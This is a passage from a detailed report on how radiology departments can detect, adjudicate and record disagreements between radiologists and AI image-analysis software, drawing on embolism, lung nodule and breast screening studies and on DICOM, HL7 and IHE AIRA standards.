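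A follow-up suggests that the trigger for a second look could depend on who read the mammogram first. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, a DeepHealth announcement (Axente, 2026), reports that general radiologists detected 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations after the programme began, up from 3.76. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%, or about 11 additional recalls for each additional cancer detected. A practice with few specialists could begin with the mammograms that general radiologists read, but it would have to monitor recalls.

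In Germany, a similar trigger prompts the same radiologist to look again. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the software at 12 screening sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The radiologist first reads the mammogram with no suspicious areas marked. If the radiologist finds nothing but the software rates the images highly suspicious, an alert shows the area and asks the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. In the AI group, the alert appeared on 2,233 of 260,739 examinations (0.9%), and radiologists accepted it on 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown.

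This kind of second look needs no separate queue, but it still takes time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in the highly suspicious group and 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified. Not all of the 204 cancers were additional detections. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, so the other reader might have found some of them anyway.

### Estimating the workload

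A department can estimate the number of reviews from four quantities and the size of its random sample:

**reviews = (N × f × r × k) + s**

N is the number of scans the software processes in a given period, and f is the share it flags. r is the share of flagged scans whose reports do not mention the finding, and k is the share of those scans that meet any further condition, such as a high score or an unopened output. The random sample adds s reviews. A department that also wants to review radiologist-only findings should add N × (1 − f) × u, where u is the share of unflagged scans on which the radiologist reports the finding.

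Staff time is the total number of reviews multiplied by the minutes per review. Dividing the total by the number of confirmed misses gives the average number of reviews per confirmed miss.

In *Cross-Check QA*, N was 111,674, f was 11.1% and the product of r and k was only 0.37%, which gives 46 reviews. A broader rule could send every rejected flag for review. If radiologists had rejected 16% of the 12,412 flags, the average rate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found for embolism software, this rule would have produced about 1,990 reviews, or roughly two a day instead of one every three weeks. At an assumed five minutes each, they would have taken 166 hours over two and a half years, compared with four hours for the 46.

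The broader rule could still be worth the time. Iversen reports that 14.4% of AI-only findings at Northwell were correct. If the same share were correct here, the 1,990 reviews would uncover about 285 missed diagnoses, or one for every seven reviews (35 minutes of work). These figures combine results from three hospital systems, two of which studied only embolism, so they are not a forecast. But they suggest that a hospital able to spare two reviews a day should consider including overrides, even though many of the disputed clots would be small.

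| Source | Trigger | Scans | Second looks | Confirmed | Second looks per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chekmeyan and colleagues | Negative report, positive AI output that nobody opened | 111,674 | 46 (0.04%) | 26 missed diagnoses | 1.8 |
| Cavallo and colleagues, cited by Topff and colleagues | Unreported nodule over 6 mm | 19,246 | 50 (0.3%) | 34 addenda | 1.5 |
| Topff and colleagues | Any of seven findings missing from the report | 25,104 | 5,289 (21.1%) | 35 relevant misses | 151 |
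| Eisemann and colleagues | Very high score, radiologist finds nothing | 260,739 | 2,233 (0.9%) | 204 cancers | 11 |
| Louis and colleagues | High score, radiologist does not recall | 208,891 | 16,763 (8.0%) | About 207 more cancers than at the earlier rate | At least 81 |

The last column is a poor guide to which trigger is best. The narrowest triggers have the lowest figures partly because they leave out most disagreements, and a three-second look at an X-ray takes much less work than a specialist's review of a mammogram.

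*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations using past scans can underestimate the extra work that disagreements create. A department should therefore recalculate its workload estimate once it has a few weeks of real cases.

### What triggers miss

Every trigger based on disagreement fails when the radiologist and the software make the same mistake. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, combining the radiologist's reading with the AI reduced errors from 29 to 7, leaving two missed clots and five false positives. These triggers also miss scans that the software did not process, about one in five in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, so the random sample should include some of them.

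A trigger for AI-only findings also leaves out cases in which the radiologist reports a disease that is not there. In the Dutch embolism study by Langius-Wiffen and colleagues, radiologists reported a clot in nine patients who, according to the expert reviewers, did not have one. These errors could have led to months of unnecessary blood thinners. The study had only about 32 radiologist-only findings among 3,316 patients, so reviewing them too would have added little work.

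German breast screening already reviews findings that a radiologist flags and the AI does not. If either of the two radiologists reading a mammogram considers it suspicious, at least three radiologists discuss it before anyone recalls the woman. Eisemann and colleagues report that 8,032 examinations in the AI group went to this discussion after the AI had tagged them as normal. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. The discussion spared about three-quarters of the women a recall, and a rule that ignored findings flagged only by radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers.

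Most of these systems also depend on software that reads reports, and it can wrongly conclude that a finding was or wasn't reported. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, 17 heart scans appeared to show a clot that the report did not mention. On rereading, 12 of them did show a clot, but the language-processing software had missed a mention of it in two of those 12 reports. This kind of error leads to an unnecessary review. The opposite error is worse, because if the software interprets "no embolism" as a report of an embolism, nobody reviews the scan.

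Vague reports also cause problems. In a sample of 529 reports from the disputed cases, Topff and colleagues found that 17.8% used expressions such as "known extensive disease", which do not name each finding. Their software would also have failed to flag a report that described a nodule but wrongly called it benign, because the nodule was in both the image and the text.

Better language models may reduce these errors. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, compared a small trained language model with a program that searched for keywords and nearby words such as "no" or "possible". Both received the same reports and the same scores from image-analysis software, and had to decide whether each report was consistent with its scores. The language model was right 98.5% of the time and the keyword program 80.5%. On a second test that included less clearly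 worded reports, the figures were 93.4% and 75.3%.

These were artificial pairings of reports with scores from other patients, and half were inconsistent by design. Real inconsistencies are much rarer in a hospital, so even a small error rate could make most alerts false alarms. The correct answers also came from automatic labels rather than radiologists. Cheng and colleagues counted "possible effusion" as inconsistent with a high score for effusion, but describe this as a convention of the test rather than a clinical rule. Each hospital has to decide whether an uncertain report counts as negative.

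Software can also recheck its own alarms before a person sees them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, used language models to look for errors in 1,000 radiology reports. A version with a separate step to remove false alarms cut the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88, with no loss in the ability to find errors. The models looked for mistakes in the reports, so a hospital would have to test whether the method also works for disagreements with image-analysis software.

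Finally, a correct review can come too late. In *Cross-Check QA*, staff completed the addendum within 24 hours of the original report in 85% of confirmed misses, so about four of the 26 patients waited longer. A day may be acceptable for a screening mammogram, but a patient with a bleed in the brain may have left the emergency department by then. The time limit should depend on the condition and include nights and weekends.

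The system should compare the report with the AI output when the radiologist signs, and again whenever an output arrives or someone changes the report. If it makes the comparison only at signing, it will miss any disagreement with an output that arrives an hour later. Late outputs were the norm in the Swiss network that Antonopoulos described.

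## Deciding who settles a disagreement

When a trigger selects a disagreement for review, someone has to decide what the report should say. Adjudication is any procedure for deciding this. The adjudicator could be the radiologist who wrote the report, a colleague, a subspecialist (a radiologist who mainly reads one part of the body) or a pair who must agree. A protocol also has to specify what the adjudicator sees and in what order, because someone who already knows both answers may pick one without examining the scan afresh.

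### Possible adjudicators

A second look by the first radiologist is better suited to AI outputs that nobody has opened than to overrides. That radiologist already knows the case and can look again within seconds. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists accepted more than 1,000 alerts to reconsider a mammogram they had cleared, but they had not seen the software's mark during their first read. The radiologist who took the 7 mm spot for a vessel had already considered the mark and rejected it, and would probably give the same answer again.

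A colleague who reviews a disagreement has no earlier answer to defend, but is not more likely to be right just because they read second. In the Singapore mammography study by Goh and colleagues, the software was right more often when it disagreed with junior residents than when it disagreed with consultants. A hospital that asks whichever trainee is free to review a consultant's override of the software may replace a better judgement with a worse one.

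Subspecialists are most useful when the disputed findings are difficult, such as clots in the smallest arteries of the lung, but few work at night. In RadNet's breast screening programme, a specialist discusses a suspicious mammogram with the first radiologist, who makes the final decision and signs the report. The first radiologist can therefore overrule both the software and the specialist.

Having two readers settle a disagreement together is the most expensive option. Each can catch the other's mistakes, but if one is much more senior, the consensus may just be that person's opinion. Having each reader write down an answer before they talk would reduce this risk.

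| Adjudicator | Sees the AI output? | Sees the first opinion? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same radiologist | Yes | Yes, it is their own | Low |
| Colleague | The department can hide it at first | The department can hide it at first | High if both are hidden |
| Subspecialist | As for a colleague | As for a colleague | High if both are hidden, but lower if the first radiologist joins the discussion |
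| Pair | Usually, in breast screening | Usually, in breast screening | Depends on whether each looks alone first |

The studies behind these examples each tested one arrangement, so they do not show which adjudicator is the most accurate.

### What the adjudicator should see

Suppose two radiologists each miss one clot in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one clot in a hundred. If the second always adopts the first's conclusion, the second reading adds nothing. Most pairs of radiologists probably fall in between, partly because a faint clot is hard for everyone to see.

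A second radiologist who reads the whole chest CT with no marks on it would remain independent, but may never notice the 7 mm spot and would then report no nodule without having considered the disputed finding. The department could instead show the location and ask what is there, without revealing who marked it. But if the review queue contains only findings that the AI alone marked, the reviewer will know that the software made every mark. Adding some findings that only a radiologist marked would make the source harder to guess.

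Hiding the source may not help, though. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI program acted as first readers. Four other radiologists then read every case with a first reader's marks on the images, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. For a random half of the cases, they were told whether the marks came from AI or a radiologist. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source.

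The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first read and 13.6% when they did not. According to the paper's abstract, the increase came from learning that the first reader was AI, but the results section seems to include human first readers as well. Either way, hiding the source appears to have made the second readers less critical. They had all received a summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes, but they could use it only if they knew which marks were the software's.

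After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI. This was mainly because the second readers were good at correcting the software's false alarms. But the software raised many more false alarms than the human first readers did, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with their 84.5%. Final accuracy was therefore lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

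The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, but no correct marks by radiologists. They did not know the source of the mark in six of the 13 cases, so distrust of AI cannot fully explain the dismissals. In 52 readings the first reader had overlooked a cancer, and the second readers found it in only 20 of them.

These rates may not apply to routine screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, and readers behave differently when they expect to find it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 34% of 758 mammograms in ordinary screening, while radiologists in a study with many cancers flagged 59% of them. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and one of the paper's authors works for the software's maker.

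A sensible compromise is for the adjudicator to record an opinion before seeing either answer, then see both answers and their sources before making the final decision. This keeps the first opinion independent and still lets the adjudicator use what they know about the software's weaknesses.

### The proposal that AI dissent requires another doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, propose a "rule of disagreement" for choosing an adjudicator. Under this rule, a doctor may proceed if the AI confirms the diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another physician if the AI contradicts it.

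The argument starts from disagreements between doctors. If two equally qualified doctors draw different conclusions from the same evidence, each has a reason to doubt their own conclusion. The doctor in charge should not dismiss the other's opinion without justification, and the two can explain their reasoning and try to persuade each other. Software cannot take part in this exchange. It may highlight part of an image, but the doctor still has to guess why that part mattered. The doctor must then either reject an opinion they cannot question or adopt one they cannot explain to the patient. Software also cannot share responsibility for a mistake.

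Kempt and Nagel compare an AI's conflicting diagnosis to one from a trusted colleague who dies before the doctor in charge can discuss it with them. They argue that the doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record. A living colleague, by contrast, can discuss the case and take responsibility.

One objection is that doctors should defer to software that is more accurate than they are. Kempt and Nagel reply that a good track record can decide a disagreement in favour of one side but does not resolve it, because nobody has explained why this patient has this diagnosis. Their argument is stronger on responsibility than on patients' health, since most patients would presumably prefer an unexplained correct diagnosis to a well-explained wrong one. But high overall accuracy does not mean the software is usually right when a radiologist disagrees with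 it. At Northwell, only 14.4% of AI-only findings were correct, so always deferring to the software would have made most of those reports worse.

Another concern is that doctors will consult the software first and fit their diagnosis to its answer. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. The German screening alerts work this way. But much radiology software shows its marks during the first read, so the doctor's agreement with it confirms the diagnosis less strongly than the rule assumes.

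Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too. The doctor and the software may agree for different reasons, by coincidence, or because both are wrong. They argue that if a second opinion is necessary because the doctor cannot question the software, it should also be necessary when the two agree. Every case would then need another doctor, and the software would save no time.

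A department can reasonably review the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree about whether there is a clot, and check only a random sample of the cases where they agree. When two yes-or-no answers conflict, one of them must be wrong. Agreements can also be mistaken, but a shared answer of "no clot" is usually right because most scans show no clot.

Jongsma and Sand return to the subject with Giorgia Pozzi in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026), which describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Consulting a second doctor could delay urgent care, and that doctor might propose yet another treatment. The first doctor might do better to treat the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty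 and choose a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every kind of disagreement.

This objection is stronger for treatment decisions, where several choices may be reasonable, than for deciding whether a scan shows a clot. It also allows for different protocols for different findings. But the rule does not specify whose conclusion goes in the report if the second doctor agrees with the software and the first is still unconvinced, so a hospital would need to specify that itself.

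### How breast screening settles disagreements

Breast screening programmes already use arbitration to decide whether to recall a woman when two readers differ or when either proposes a recall. In Germany, the two readers first work without seeing each other's opinion. According to *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, a third physician then joins them to discuss a suspicious mammogram and also carries out the follow-up assessment. In the UK, each screening service sets its own policy. Some arbitrate only when the readers differ, while others arbitrate every proposed recall.

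In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, an AI alert did not count as a vote in this discussion. If the radiologist who had cleared the mammogram rejected the alert, the disagreement ended there unless the other reader had independently found something suspicious. If the radiologist accepted it, the case could go to the usual discussion, and many accepted alerts did not lead to a recall.

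*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes two Swedish trials that used AI in other ways. In MASAI, the software's risk score determined how much human reading each mammogram received, but it was not a separate vote for an arbitrator to weigh. Sorting mammograms this way halved the workload without increasing recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection held steady, but arbitrations rose by 38%. A later analysis of that trial suggests that radiologists in the consensus discussions gave less weight to the software's flags than to those of human readers.

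Using AI as a third reader adds even more discussions. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two readers alone would have sent 1,403 of 15,356 examinations to a consensus meeting, and the software's flags raised this to 2,264. The 861 additional discussions led to 149 more recalls and to 10 more cancers being found, or one for every 86 discussions. A department would need to decide whether its senior readers have time for the extra discussions.

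### A test of arbitration on 50,000 women

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of arbitration with AI. It used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS screening centres in London to compare the original two human readers with the first reader paired with Google's AI software. After exclusions, mostly of examinations that the software could not process, 45,602 women remained.

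The first centre arbitrated only when the readers differed about a recall, and the second arbitrated every proposed recall. Applying these rules to both arms produced 8,732 cases for arbitration. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then made new decisions on all of them. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms before seeing the previous opinions. For cases from the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and the software's marks at the same time, so they knew which came from AI. The software showed boxes around suspicious areas but no scores.

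The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months, whether at the original screening, between screening rounds (an interval cancer, usually found through symptoms) or at the next round. Neither arm could be expected to find all of these cancers on the original mammogram, so sensitivity was low, at 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with AI as the second reader. Specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%, respectively.

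The study tested whether AI was "noninferior" in sensitivity, meaning no more than 5 percentage points worse. This margin is generous, equal to about 36 of the 723 cancers, but the results were much better than the test required. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better.

Arbitration changed the results considerably in both arms. In the table, the figures before arbitration treat a recall by either reader as a recall.

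| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Detection of cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Detection of interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Detection of next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

In the AI arm, arbitration prevented the recall of roughly 3,900 women without cancer, but also of 117 women with cancer, 93 of whom had interval or next-round cancers. This removed most of the software's apparent advantage in finding cancers early. After arbitration, the AI arm detected 31 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 21 in the human arm.

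The two centres' rules also affected the outcome. AI lowered the recall rate from 4.3% to 3.7% at the first centre but made almost no difference at the second. This is likely because the first centre did not arbitrate a recall when both readers agreed on it. A human and the software probably agreed on false recalls less often than two humans did, so more false recalls went to arbitration.

### The cancers that arbitrators overruled

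In 93 women with cancer, the software recommended a recall and the arbitrating pair overruled it. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. (This is a different group from the 93 interval and next-round cancers in the previous count, which included cases that only the first human reader had flagged.)

Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. The software had marked only the cancer in 24 of them, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had marked the wrong place, so many of the warnings the arbitrators dismissed did not point to the cancer. If those 36 women had been recalled, doctors might have found the cancer by luck, but they might also have examined a harmless spot and wrongly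 reassured the patient.

The same problem affects the software's early-detection figures. On its own, the software flagged 27% of women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers. These figures fell to 16% and 15% when the researchers also required it to mark the right place.

Earlier mammograms may explain some of the other decisions. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Arbitrators reported that the earlier images had changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of the cases that had them. The software did not analyse earlier images, and Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed marks on areas that looked unchanged. False marks may also have made arbitrators less confident in the correct ones. The software averaged 1.27 false marks per case among the overruled cancers, compared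 with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

The arbitrators also had good reason to be sceptical of the software. They correctly rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, about 25 for each correctly flagged cancer they overruled. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, so their decisions might change with experience and feedback. Trusting the software more would not necessarily improve those decisions, because arbitrators could also accept more false recalls.

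### How much time the AI saved

Replacing the second reader halved the number of initial human readings, but arbitration used up some of the time saved. Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as much reader time as five initial readings.

| | First centre | Second centre | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial human readings, without AI | 46,038 | 45,166 | 91,204 |
| Initial human readings, with AI | 23,019 | 22,583 | 45,602 |
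| Arbitrations, without AI | 891 | 2,558 | 3,449 |
| Arbitrations, with AI | 2,158 | 3,125 | 5,283 |
| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% | +53% |
| Published time saving | 36% | 44% | 40% |
| Saving when both arms include arbitration | 33% | 34% | 34% |

The published saving of 40% appears too high. Across both centres, the human arm needed 91,204 readings plus arbitration equivalent to another 17,245, for a total of 108,449. The AI arm needed 45,602 readings plus arbitration equivalent to another 26,415, for a total of 72,017. The difference is 36,432, or 34% of the human total. The published figure divides the same difference by 91,204, which leaves out the time the human arm spent on arbitration.

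Two humans would still have to read the 4,354 examinations that the software could not process. Including these lowers the saving to about 31%. The paper's discussion suggests that its figures already account for these examinations, but the calculation above reproduces the published figures without them.

The assumption about arbitration time comes from a 2005 study, so a department should time its own arbitrations. If an arbitration took as long as ten readings, the saving would be about 22% before counting the excluded examinations. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 readings. It seems real, though smaller than published, and it may not help a centre where the few people qualified to arbitrate are already the bottleneck.

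Google developed the software and employs several of the study's authors, while a UK public research body funded the work. The arbitrators' decisions also had no consequences for patients. A live trial would show whether arbitrators recall more women when a mistake could delay a diagnosis.

### What carries over to emergency CT

Emergency CT scans rarely have a second reader, so there may be nobody available to arbitrate. It is also impractical for two readers to meet and reach consensus on most urgent scans, because minutes can matter.

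A hospital could instead divide the decision into steps. The software would first alert the radiologist who read the scan, and that radiologist would look again immediately. If the radiologist still rejected a finding that could change treatment that night, a colleague on site or working remotely would review it within a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes. If nobody answered, the first radiologist's conclusion would stand for the moment, and the radiologist would tell the treating doctor about the disputed finding. A subspecialist would review the scan the next morning.

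Treating every disputed finding as real while waiting for a further opinion would not be safe, because blood thinners could seriously harm a patient like the one Pozzi and colleagues describe. The treating doctor needs to know that the finding is uncertain, how large it is and when the further opinion will arrive. Unlike screening arbitrators, emergency doctors can examine the patient, order another test or repeat the scan within hours.

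The NHS findings about location also apply to CT. An adjudicator who records only that a clot is present may appear to confirm the software's output, even if the adjudicator saw the clot in a different artery. Comparing the location the software marked with the one the adjudicator identified would show whether the software had found the clot or only flagged the right patient.

The number of cases may be manageable for a single condition. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, lung clots flagged only by the AI averaged about one every two days across eight sites. No single hospital could justify keeping a chest specialist on duty overnight for that, but a group of hospitals could share one on call for several urgent conditions.

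## Recording disagreements

Suppose a second radiologist reviews the 7 mm spot from the earlier example and decides it is a nodule after all. The corrected report helps that patient but does not show which version of the software made the mark, whether the first radiologist saw the mark before signing, or why they rejected it. A department that wants to learn from the disagreement has to record these details at the time, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

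### A completed record

The table shows an invented record for this case. The quality log in the last column is a database that the department keeps separate from patients' files.

| Item | Example entry | Where it can live |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Chest CT no. 48213, completed 9 March 2026, 10:12 | PACS and RIS |
| AI tool and version | Lung nodule software, version 3.2 | PACS |
| AI output and score | Solid nodule, 7 mm, right upper lobe, score 0.81. Reached PACS at 10:20 | PACS |
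| Whether and when opened | Opened at 10:36 | Audit log of the image viewer |
| Radiologist's first conclusion | No nodule, entered at 10:35 | Quality log |
| Radiologist's final conclusion | No nodule, report signed at 10:44 | Report |
| Reason for override | Normal structure: vessel seen end-on | Quality log |
| Adjudicator's decision | Chest radiologist, 10 March, 09:15. Before seeing either answer: nodule. Final: solid nodule, 7 mm, where the software marked it | Quality log, with an addendum to the report |
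| Later outcome | CT on 14 September 2026: nodule still 7 mm. Next CT due September 2027 | Quality log |

The version number matters because vendors often update their software. In Hall's *The Reading Room Podcast* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg points out that a newer version may give a different output for the same scan. A department that did not save the original output could not prove what it was.

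The first conclusion is useful only if the radiologist reached it before seeing the AI output. If the AI's marks were on the screen from the start, the entry should be "not recorded". Copying the final conclusion into this field would falsely suggest an independent reading.

In the last entry, the September scan supports the adjudicator's view that the spot is a nodule, but nobody knows yet whether it is cancer. Someone has to return to the record after the next scan, so the log should also name that person.

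### The standards that carry it

Hospital systems from different vendors can exchange these items only if they use the same formats. DICOM is the standard format for medical images and the data attached to them. A DICOM Structured Report stores a finding as coded data, such as its type, size and location, and a DICOM Segmentation stores its outline. HL7 is a standard for messages between hospital systems, including the orders and results that pass through the RIS.

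The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, describes how these standards work in routine reporting. When the radiographer marks an examination as complete in the RIS, the AI platform analyses the images. It sends its marks and coded findings to PACS in DICOM format. It also sends the RIS an HL7 message with the name of any abnormality in field OBX-5 and any urgent alert in OBX-8. A status code of "A" in field ORC-5 of the same message marks the analysis as finished, and the RIS then moves the examination onto the radiologists' worklist.

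The College also wants the platform to send a declaration with each examination, listing the abnormalities the software checked for and its sensitivity and specificity for each. Anyone who later counts disagreements could use the list to exclude findings the software did not check for.

Under the draft, AI results should be in PACS before the radiologist starts, and the College describes it as rare for a radiologist to report before the AI analysis is available. It was not rare in the Swiss network that Antonopoulos described, so the record needs to include both when the output arrived and when someone opened it.

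The draft would replace earlier guidance, which AuntMinnieEurope summarises in *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*. As of early October 2026, the College does not appear to have published a final version, so the details may still change.

### Why some marks cannot be hidden

Much radiology software returns its result as a secondary capture, a new image with a box or arrow drawn into it. The mark replaces the original pixels, so radiologists can't switch it off in the viewer as they could a separate layer. The unmarked scan normally stays in PACS, but to hide the mark until the radiologist has reached a conclusion, the department has to withhold the entire marked copy.

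A Segmentation and a presentation state (a DICOM file that stores display settings and annotations) both keep the mark in a separate file. The viewer draws the mark over the scan and can remove it. The College prefers this for trainees, who should interpret the images before they see the AI analysis, and warns that they cannot "unsee" a secondary capture. The same reasoning applies to an adjudicator who should form an opinion before seeing either answer. The draft still accepts secondary captures, presumably because so many products produce them.

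Secondary captures also make a poorer record. If one image shows three marked nodules and the second is really a vessel, the radiologist can only accept or reject the whole image.

### Recording the radiologist's verdict

The College's draft covers how AI results get from the software to the radiologist, but not how to record the radiologist's response. For further guidance it refers to the AI Results (AIR) profile from IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organisation that specifies how medical systems should use standards such as DICOM together. AIR deals mainly with how systems encode, send and display AI results.

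Kämmerer (2025), in *AIGI*, describes a 2024 test event in Trieste where the gap became clear. Participants from nine organisations connected eight systems to test AI in reporting chest and head scans. They concluded that they needed a new profile for passing on the assessment of AI findings. The result was IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). It is still in trial implementation, so vendors can build and test it, but IHE may revise it.

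AIRA gives each AI result one of six statuses:

- **Accepted:** the assessor considers the result correct.
- **Modified:** the assessor corrected it, for example from 8 mm to 5 mm.
- **Rejected:** the assessor considers it wrong, as with an AI-only finding that the radiologist has overridden.
- **Added:** the software missed a finding that the assessor supplied, which makes it a radiologist-only finding.
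- **Unable to assess:** the assessor looked and could not tell.
- **Unassessed:** nobody has assessed it.

The system stores these statuses in a Structured Report alongside the scan. Another code shows whether the verdict came from one person, several people or an automatic comparison with the radiologist's report. When a person gives the verdict, the file also contains their name and the time.

AIRA's codes do not cover everything in the example, such as the reason for a rejection. IHE has left open whether to add severity levels. Without them, a rejected 2 mm speck and a rejected 20 mm mass would get the same code. The time of opening has to come from another source, and IHE strongly recommends an audit trail that logs when and where systems display the results. The result includes the software version only if the vendor supplied it.

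For performance monitoring with AIRA, IHE describes a process in which staff document the software's errors and every remaining result counts as accepted. This could distort a record of disagreements, because an output that nobody opened would count as an agreement. A department should give such outputs the status "unassessed" instead.

The other problem is that AIRA has the image archive hide rejected results from ordinary users, so that nobody acts on a false finding by accident. Authorised staff can still retrieve them, but an adjudicator using an ordinary viewer might not find the mark on the 7 mm spot, which the radiologist was wrong to reject. Adjudicators therefore need access to hidden results. For urgent conditions, the department should also wait for the adjudicator's decision before hiding a disputed result, because the treating doctor may need to see it that night.

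### Ways to capture a disagreement

The simplest way to record a disagreement is to write a sentence in the radiology report, such as "AI marked a nodule in the right upper lobe; this is a vessel." The next doctor can read it, and the hospital needs no new software. But radiologists word these sentences differently or leave them out, and writing them takes time, as one reader of stroke scans complained to the College. A department that wanted to count its overrides would have to search thousands of reports for them.

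A button in PACS is a quicker way to record a disagreement. Carey's *ECR* (2026), a news report from the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, describes a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that aims to let radiologists reject an AI result in PACS "when it is really wrong". The report gives no results. Sergey Morozov, who presented the pilot, stressed that somebody has to check what radiologists reject. Reviewers at Northwell found that some rejected results were correct, so a department that treated every rejection as a software error would blame the software for some of its radiologists' mistakes.

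A reject button also gives an incomplete count of disagreements. When the software misses a nodule, there is no mark to reject. A radiologist who does not press the button may have agreed with the result, ignored it or been too busy. If radiologists press it only when the software is "really wrong", the department will not learn about smaller or doubtful differences.

Automatic comparison of the report with the AI output avoids most of these gaps. It covers every scan that the software processed, finds disagreements in both directions and requires no extra work from the radiologist. Its weakness is that reports can omit information the comparison needs. *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* (Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), the proposal that led to AIRA, gives the example of a scan on which the software finds no collapsed lung and the report does not mention one. The radiologist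 may have looked and agreed, or may have missed it. Language-processing software can also misread a report, and it cannot determine why a radiologist overrode a mark unless the report explains it. DICOM currently lets only a human verify a Structured Report, so AIRA marks verdicts from automatic comparison as unverified.

### Recording the reason

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for structured records of overrides. The proposal is for software that recommends treatment for chronic diseases such as heart failure. Each record contains the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response, what the clinician did instead, who the clinician was, the organisational setting and the later outcome.

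Singh and colleagues want clinicians to accept, modify or reject a recommendation with one or two clicks, because they consider even ten seconds of data entry too much for someone who handles dozens an hour. They also want the system to record what the clinician chose instead, because a rejection alone shows only what the clinician did not want. In radiology, "5 mm, not 8 mm" is more informative than "rejected". They say free text loses the information most useful for improving the software.

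One classification divides overrides into five types by cause. The clinician may know something the software does not, or may judge the same information differently. The clinician may agree with the recommendation but lack the time or staff to follow it. A local protocol may take precedence, or the clinician may lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

A radiology department would have to adapt these types, since its software mostly reports findings rather than recommending treatment. A short menu might offer "unchanged from an earlier scan", "normal structure", "image artefact", "too small to report" and "other". The first option matters because some software analyses only the current examination. In Hall's podcast, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital describes ultrasound software that may recommend a biopsy of a breast mass that she knows has been stable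 for a year. Her override would be correct, and the vendor could learn from her reason what the software lacks.

Few radiologists would select lack of skill as their reason for overriding the AI. Singh and colleagues instead propose inferring skill gaps from each clinician's pattern of overrides and showing them to supervisors. This could help with training, but radiologists who know that their rejections affect a skill rating have a reason to reject less often. The proposal is also still only a plan, developed from work on a single platform. Singh and colleagues say they are still testing its predictions and will report the results separately.

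The most practical design for a radiology department is probably software that compares the report with the AI output when the radiologist signs, and requests a reason only if the two differ on something that matters. AIRA allows for this combination of an automatic assessment followed by a human one. If the request leads the radiologist to look again and change the report, the system should save both versions.

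### An experiment on keeping or deleting AI results

A record may also affect the decisions it documents. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with six radiologists, who each read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT.

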